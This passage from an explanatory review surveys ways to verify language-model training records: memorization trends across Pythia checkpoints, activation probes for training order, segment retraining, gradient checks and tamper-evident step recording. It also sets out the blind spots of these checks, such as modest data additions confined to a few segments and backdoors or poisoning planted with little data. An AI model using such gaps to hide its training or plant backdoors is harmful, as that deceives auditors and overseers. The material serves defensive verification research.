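*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* checked the finding with a different method. It started from the model's published initial weights, repeated some of the training on each version of the Pile, and measured how far the resulting weights were from the published ones. The original Pile came closer in every setup tested on both versions. In the best reproduction, the distance was 2.36 with the original Pile and 2.63 with the deduplicated one. As a control, the paper repeated the first 1,000 training steps of the deduplicated 70-million-parameter model, and there the deduplicated Pile came closer, as expected.

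None of these reproductions matched the published weights exactly. Changing how the computation was divided among processors altered the distance by up to 1.4, several times the gap between the two datasets. The researcher called the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". This evidence and the correlation test, which does not depend on reproducing the run, together leave little doubt that the label is wrong.

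The same investigation found that the files published as the ordinary Pythia 2.8B were corrupt. In the main weight files, every checkpoint was a near copy of the final model labelled as deduplicated. This probably explains why Kuditipudi and colleagues got almost the same p-value for the two models (5 × 10⁻⁶² and 1 × 10⁻⁶⁰). The match for the ordinary model is therefore not independent evidence that the test works.

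EleutherAI staff, including Stella Biderman, helped with the investigation, and EleutherAI began repairing the corrupt files. It does not appear to have published a formal correction of the training-data label.

Other Pythia models have had similar problems. According to an unsigned web note, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, the pages for the 14- and 31-million-parameter models hosted models trained on the deduplicated Pile until late February 2026, when models trained on the original Pile replaced them. Some published comparisons between random seeds therefore also involved an unreported difference in training data.

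These mistakes appear to have been honest, and the correct training order was already public. A verifier who finds no match with a declared order usually has no other order to try, and would learn only that either the declaration is wrong or the model's memory is too weak for the test.

### How much of the order a match supports

A strong match supports the broad order of the declared data but is little evidence for the finer order. Suppose likelihood rises steadily through a run, and the trainer divides the true order into ten equal blocks and shuffles the texts within each one. The new positions would have a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, so the test result would weaken by only about 1%. With 143 blocks, the number of regular segments in a Pythia run, it would weaken by about 0.005%.

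False entries are also hard to notice. If a random tenth of the listed texts had never been used, the correlation would fall by roughly a tenth, and the p-value for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model would still be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. To check a particular segment, a verifier has to compare the checkpoints on either side of it.

The test also assumes that examples seen later in training leave a stronger trace. If the trace is strongest for examples seen earlier, as it can be when the learning rate falls to zero, the rank correlation understates how much the order affected the model.

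The trace remains after fine-tuning, so a match does not rule out further training on other data after the declared run.

### Early and late in the activations

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, may also carry information about when it learned something. *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B in six stages. The researchers took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced each name with a made-up one, and divided the people among the stages. In each stage, the model trained for five epochs on four questions and answers about each of that stage's people, such as when they were born.

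The researchers then asked the model a new kind of question, such as what a made-up name meant, and recorded its activations. They averaged the activations over all the names from each stage and projected the six averages onto a plane. The averages lay almost on a straight line, in training order. Four separate fine-tuning runs with different names produced roughly parallel lines.

Probes, which are simple classifiers that take the activations as input, could classify individual names by training stage. A probe trained on names from the first and last stages classified other names from those stages with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for neighbouring stages, especially early ones. With more natural names, such as "prickly cyan mouse", and more varied sentences, accuracy in distinguishing the first stage from the last was about 80%.

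The signal is more than a difference in the model's confidence. When the researchers balanced the two groups on six measures of the activations and, separately, on seven measures of the model's output, the probes lost little accuracy at most positions in the text. They also found the effect in three Qwen2.5 models and in Llama 3.1 8B, which they fine-tuned with a method that takes less compute.

#### Recency, repetition and mixed data

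When the researchers trained the model again on the data from one earlier stage, the average for that stage moved to the most recent end of the line. The activations therefore mainly reflect when the model last saw the data, not when it first did. The extra training also sometimes reversed the order of the other stages, so a verifier could misdate data that the model had not seen again.

Training on one stage for 15 epochs instead of five also moved its average further toward the recent end. All six stages stayed in the right order, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a large enough difference in epochs would make heavily repeated data look newer than data used later.

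Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model for 30 more epochs on a shuffled mixture of all six stages. Probe accuracy for the first and last stages fell from over 90% to about 63%, or from about 80% to 60% with the more natural names. It fell mostly in the first few epochs, then stayed fairly flat. Since the model had seen all the data equally recently, the remaining signal cannot simply reflect recency. They leave open what it does reflect.

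#### Why pretraining may be different

These experiments separated the data far more sharply than pretraining does. Each made-up name appeared in only one stage, and the model saw it about 20 times within roughly 400 steps. In a shuffled pretraining run, documents about a well-known person appear throughout, so a probe has no single stage to find. The 30 epochs on mixed data are closer to this, and they removed most of the signal.

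Krasheninnikov and colleagues also used a constant learning rate and no weight decay, and they reset the optimizer between stages. The six stages took about 2,500 steps in total, compared with 143,000 for Pythia. The experiments therefore leave out much of what controls forgetting in a long training run.

A probe also needs examples with known dates to learn from, and in a dispute those would come from the trainer. A verifier might avoid this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on new data in a known order, finding the direction that tracks that order, and using it to look for the order of the pretraining data. In the experiments, a direction calculated from the last two stages alone also put the earlier four in the right order, and the parallel lines suggest that the pretrained model already had such a direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose this method as future work and do not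 know whether the signal appears in models trained from scratch.

### From a trend to a date

The correlation test can support a declared training order as a whole. The probes can roughly label a name as early or late if it appeared in only one stage of fine-tuning, but dating a single document is much harder.

Even a correlation of 0.1, the top of the usual range, barely narrows down when a text was used. If nothing is known about a text, its position in a 143,000-step run has a standard deviation of about 41,300 steps. A straight-line estimate based on the text's likelihood multiplies this by √(1 − 0.1²), which reduces it to about 41,100 steps. Someone who used the likelihood to guess which half of the run the text came from would be right about 53% of the time.

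Averaging helps if many texts share an unknown date. With a correlation of 0.08, as in Pythia 6.9B, and a straight-line trend, the average log-likelihood, after subtracting the reference, rises by about 0.28 standard deviations from the start of the run to the end. The standard error of the estimated date, as a share of the run, is therefore about 1/(0.28√n):

| Texts with the same date | Standard error of the date |
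|---|---|
| 1 | More than three times the length of the run |
| 100 | About 51,000 steps |
| 10,000 | About 5,100 steps |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the verifier already knows the trend and that the texts resemble a random sample of the training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested for a trend but did not try to date groups this way.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues came closest to dating single examples. They trained a model in two stages on questions about the same people, but used different questions in each stage, so a probe had to recognize when the model had trained on a particular question. The probe was only about 60% accurate, and the signal disappeared after further training on mixed data.

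## Undeclared data and the checks that can catch it

Tests on neighbouring checkpoints can confirm that a trainer used the data it declared, but they cannot show that it used nothing else. A verifier can only measure the loss on texts it has. If a trainer mixes pirated books into a segment, the model still trains on the declared texts, and the loss on them still drops as expected. The loss on the books drops too, but the verifier does not know which books to test.

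To find undeclared data, a verifier can look for unusual changes in the weights, repeat part of the training, or test texts it suspects. A trainer who plans ahead can also record every step as it happens.

### Adding data to one segment

Choi and colleagues simulated a trainer who used all the declared data plus some undeclared text. They trained GPT-2 and altered a single segment: the 1st, the 10th, or the 18th, which was the last. In one version, they added 50% more web text from the same source, about 246 million tokens. In another, they added 5% more data, about 25 million tokens of GitHub code. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

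On a 1% sample of the declared texts, the memorization test gave the same results as for an honest run. But the size of the weight change between checkpoints spiked visibly in the altered segments. When the researchers retrained these segments on the declared data alone, the resulting checkpoints were farther from the altered ones than honest repetitions were from each other, so retraining exposed both kinds of addition.

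Choi and colleagues also tried a smaller addition with Pythia 70M, putting 1/32 more text from the deduplicated Pile into the 1st, 72nd or 143rd segment. Retraining again distinguished the altered segments from honest ones. The weight change spiked visibly for the 72nd segment, in the middle of training, but they do not report a spike for the other two. The size of the weight change therefore seems to be a less reliable check than retraining.

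Even 1/32 of a Pythia segment is about 65 million tokens, or 650 books of 100,000 tokens each. One such book would be only 0.005% of the segment. Choi and colleagues therefore warn that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations, or backdoors that a trainer plants with a small amount of data.

The weight-change test also works only by comparing segments with each other. If a trainer adds data to every segment, all the changes grow and none stands out. The full procedure therefore includes retraining a few random segments, which should catch additions spread over much of the run. If the trainer replaces declared data instead of adding to it, the weight change may look normal, but the bound on skipped data can flag the segment. The main case these checks miss is a modest addition to a few segments. Choi and colleagues also list misreported training settings and combinations of known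 attacks as unsolved problems.

### Retraining a segment

To retrain a segment, the verifier starts from the trainer's checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, repeats the declared steps and gets new weights Ŵᵢ. The verifier then compares these with the trainer's next checkpoint, Wᵢ. Choi and colleagues use a measure from earlier research on "proof of learning", which lets someone prove that they did the work of training a model:

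error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½ (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)]

Here ‖ ‖ is the ordinary distance between two sets of weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. The error is the distance between the two runs' end points divided by the average distance the runs moved. If both runs moved a distance of 10 and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 0.05.

Even an honest repetition rarely gives an error of exactly zero, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which processors add numbers, which can vary with the hardware. The verifier therefore sets a tolerance ε such that an honest repetition has an error below ε with a probability of more than 1 − δ, where δ is small. With a larger ε, the verifier rejects fewer honest trainers but misses more small additions of data. The verifier can choose ε by retraining on the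 same data several times and measuring how much the results differ. If a segment fails, Choi and colleagues recommend retraining it again to check that the trainer's checkpoint is a clear outlier.

The verifier also needs the optimizer's running averages from the start of the segment and hardware that can closely reproduce the run, which was already difficult in the attempts to reproduce Pythia 2.8B.

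Retraining one of Pythia's 143 segments costs 0.7% of the original training compute. If a share s of the segments contains undeclared data and the verifier retrains k segments at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

or slightly more, because the verifier never picks the same segment twice. If 14 of the 143 segments contain undeclared data, the verifier has to retrain 27 for a 95% chance of finding one, which costs 19% of the training compute. If only one segment contains such data, retraining ten at random finds it just 7% of the time.

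Checking shorter segments takes much less computation. With a checkpoint every 50 steps, if a tenth of all segments are false, retraining 29 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. This takes 1,450 steps, or 1% of a Pythia run. But the trainer would have to save almost 2,900 checkpoints and keep them at least until the verifier has chosen which ones to examine.

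In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested a scheme of this kind. The trainer commits to checkpoints at the end of every epoch, and the verifier retrains ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each. The trainer must commit to the whole run before learning which segments the verifier will check, since it could otherwise behave honestly in those segments alone. The researchers set the tolerance at ten times the largest error they found when repeating segments of their own honest run.

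The check was tested on three types of small network, none of them a language model. When the simulated trainer corrupted at least 10% of the training examples, for example by swapping labels, every run failed the check. When the trainer invented the last 10% of the run, between 31% and 49% of runs passed, compared with a predicted maximum of 35%. None passed when the trainer invented half of the run.

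Hardware differences were a problem for the image classifier, whose tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. One run passed even though the verifier had drawn a segment that was partly invented. With a tolerance near the top of that range, the check would probably miss most small additions. Nguyen and colleagues expect training on undeclared data to fail the check too, but they did not test this directly, and their largest model had about 500,000 parameters. Checking a submission took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole system needs 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one full retraining, mainly because the verifier also trains a reference model for a separate statistical test.

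Su and colleagues compare gradients instead of weights. They argue that an optimizer's clipping and scaling can hide a deviation in the weights, and that a single distance can hide a change concentrated in a few weights. They first run the declared training on different processors to measure how much gradients vary in honest training. Differences beyond that range count as a violation. For fine-tuning Qwen3, the checks added 14.3% to the computation, not counting this calibration. The method detected every simulated case of skipped data, outdated gradients, reduced numerical precision and altered input data. It isn't designed to catch changes that stay within the honest range.

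### Testing suspect texts

Sometimes the verifier has texts that the trainer may have used without declaring them, such as books supplied by a publisher or questions supplied by the maker of a benchmark. The verifier can compute the memorization delta of these texts between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and compare it with that of similar unseen texts. Ideally, the unseen texts are a random sample of the same collection that its owner never released.

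If the model trained on all the suspect texts in segment 40, the difference in deltas should be close to zero in the first 39 segments, clearly positive in segment 40, and slightly negative afterward as the trace fades.

Searching the whole run requires more evidence than testing one segment. With 143 segments and a 5% significance level, about seven would look suspicious by chance. The usual correction divides the 5% by 143. With that correction, the verifier in the earlier example would need about 400 texts in each set, up from 175 for a single comparison.

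This check works only if the trainer used the texts close together. If it shuffled 400 texts through the whole run, each segment would contain about three of them, and no segment would stand out. The verifier could compare the first checkpoint with the last instead, but much of the effect would have faded by then.

Choi and colleagues list checking for one particular text as a possible goal for a verifier, but they did not test this in their experiments with added data. Such a check would probably be difficult. Under the assumptions used earlier for a single 2,048-token sequence in Pythia 1B, a verifier searching all 143 segments would need a threshold so strict that the test would catch the sequence only about 2% of the time.

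A whole book is easier to detect because it contains about 50 such sequences. If the model trained on all of them in the same segment and their losses varied independently, the average would be about nine standard errors above zero. But losses on passages from one book tend to vary together, and a trainer may shuffle the passages separately, which can spread them across segments.

A positive result is evidence that the model trained in that segment on the suspect texts or something very similar. The declared data could contain a near copy or a long quotation, so the verifier should search it for overlaps before accusing the trainer. For a stronger test, the verifier can retrain the segment on the declared data and compare the new checkpoint's loss on the suspect texts with that of the trainer's checkpoint. Both models start from the same weights and train on the same declared texts, so near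 copies in those texts and general improvement should affect both equally. If the trainer's checkpoint has a lower loss by more than the normal variation between repeated runs, the declared data cannot explain the gap. Choi and colleagues compare only the weights of retrained models, so this loss comparison still needs testing.

A negative result is useful only if the test could have detected the texts. To check this, the verifier can run the same test on an equal number of declared texts of the same kind and length from that segment. If the declared texts show a clear effect and the suspect texts do not, the model probably did not train on the suspect texts in that segment. The trainer may still have used other undeclared texts, or a translation or paraphrase of the suspect ones. The test could also miss texts used in the final steps of a run whose learning rate falls to zero.

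A verifier who suspects a kind of data rather than specific texts can look for an unexplained improvement on that kind of data, like the gain on unused arXiv papers in the OLMo 2 experiment. If a model suddenly gets better at predicting medical records during a segment with no declared medical text, the verifier has a good reason to retrain that segment, though the improvement does not identify any document.

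### Recording every step

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, criticize memorization tests for their blindness to added data: a model can show the right pattern on the declared texts and still have trained on others. They propose that the trainer run a recording program alongside training. For each step, the program

1. records short summaries of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch before the step
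2. records summaries of the weights and the optimizer state afterwards
3. computes a random number from these entries, which decides whether to repeat the step
4. if so, repeats the declared step and compares the results.

The program signs each record and links it to the previous one with a hash. The state after one step must match the state before the next, so the trainer cannot insert an undeclared step between them without breaking the chain. If the trainer instead adds an undeclared text to a batch, repeating the step on the batch as declared gives different weights. The trainer cannot know in advance which steps the program will repeat, because the random number that selects them depends on the result of each step.

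Storing all the weights at every step would take far too much space. Instead, the program multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q with few columns and stores a hash of the product θQ. In exact arithmetic, a change to one row of θ can leave θQ the same only if it alters more weights in that row than Q has columns. Changing a few weights will therefore almost certainly change the hash.

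The record also contains a hash of every token sequence of a chosen length in the training data. A verifier with a suspect text can hash its passages and look for matches. This can show that a text is absent as well as present, which a memorization test cannot do reliably for a single document. But it requires identical wording, so it would miss a paraphrase.

In the experiments, the program repeated 1% of the steps. If k steps contain undeclared data and repeating any one of them would reveal it, the chance of escaping detection is 0.99ᵏ. This is 99% for one step, 37% for 100 steps and 5% for 300.

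Liu and Sharma tested the system by adding, replacing or removing training sequences. It detected all three almost every time at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model (plant harmful behaviour through its training data). However, they spread the changes evenly over training, and the same formula implies that changes confined to a few steps would be much harder to catch. The system also did far better at finding added data than the statistical tests from Choi and colleagues, whose full procedure unsurprisingly relies on retraining, not those tests, to find such data.

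Recording increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a model with 2.02 billion parameters split between two processors.

The guarantee depends on Liu and Sharma's assumption that the trainer cannot alter or imitate the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own computers. They disguise the program's code to make both difficult and describe part of the protection as "best-effort". A cryptographic proof could replace this assumption, but it would be slower. The system also does not establish where the initial weights came from. A model trained on undeclared data before the first record could therefore pass, unless the verifier separately checks the initial weights, e.g. by confirming that they are random and derived from a hash.

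The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the measured detection rates because it has to allow for changes designed to leave the summary intact. Liu and Sharma tried to construct such changes for a model with 100 million parameters, and the summary exposed every attempt they report.

A trainer has to install the system before training starts. For existing models such as Pythia and OLMo, a verifier has to rely on the saved checkpoints and the published data order.

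### Memorization tests in international agreements

Countries that agree to limit AI development may want to check each other's declarations about training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, proposes memorization tests as a supplementary check. To check training records, inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared run on secure computers that both sides trust.

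Retraining a segment shows that the declared data lead from one checkpoint to the next, but it does not rule out a false history built to pass that test. Baker and colleagues therefore add conditions that an honestly reported run should meet, including those Choi and colleagues proposed: random initial weights and data order, no abrupt jumps in the weights, and memorization of the most recent data at each checkpoint. Checking every segment against these conditions helps catch a history joined from two runs, which may have only one false transition that retraining randomly chosen segments would probably miss.

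Baker and colleagues point out that these methods have had only limited testing, and that it is unclear which combination of conditions would be enough.

Baker and colleagues' proposal also includes a check for large amounts of undeclared data that does not depend on memorization. Inspectors estimate how much computation a data centre performed and compare it with what the declared work required. If a trainer secretly used 50% more data throughout a run, it would need about 50% more computation. The extra computation for a few books would be too small to distinguish from measurement error, which Baker and colleagues expect may remain significant.

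Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also pair memorization tests with segment retraining. They rate the feasibility of this approach as medium and estimate that it needs one to three years of development. They say it is unclear whether the approach would withstand a determined adversary, and warn that it may be impossible to show that only the declared training history could have produced a model.
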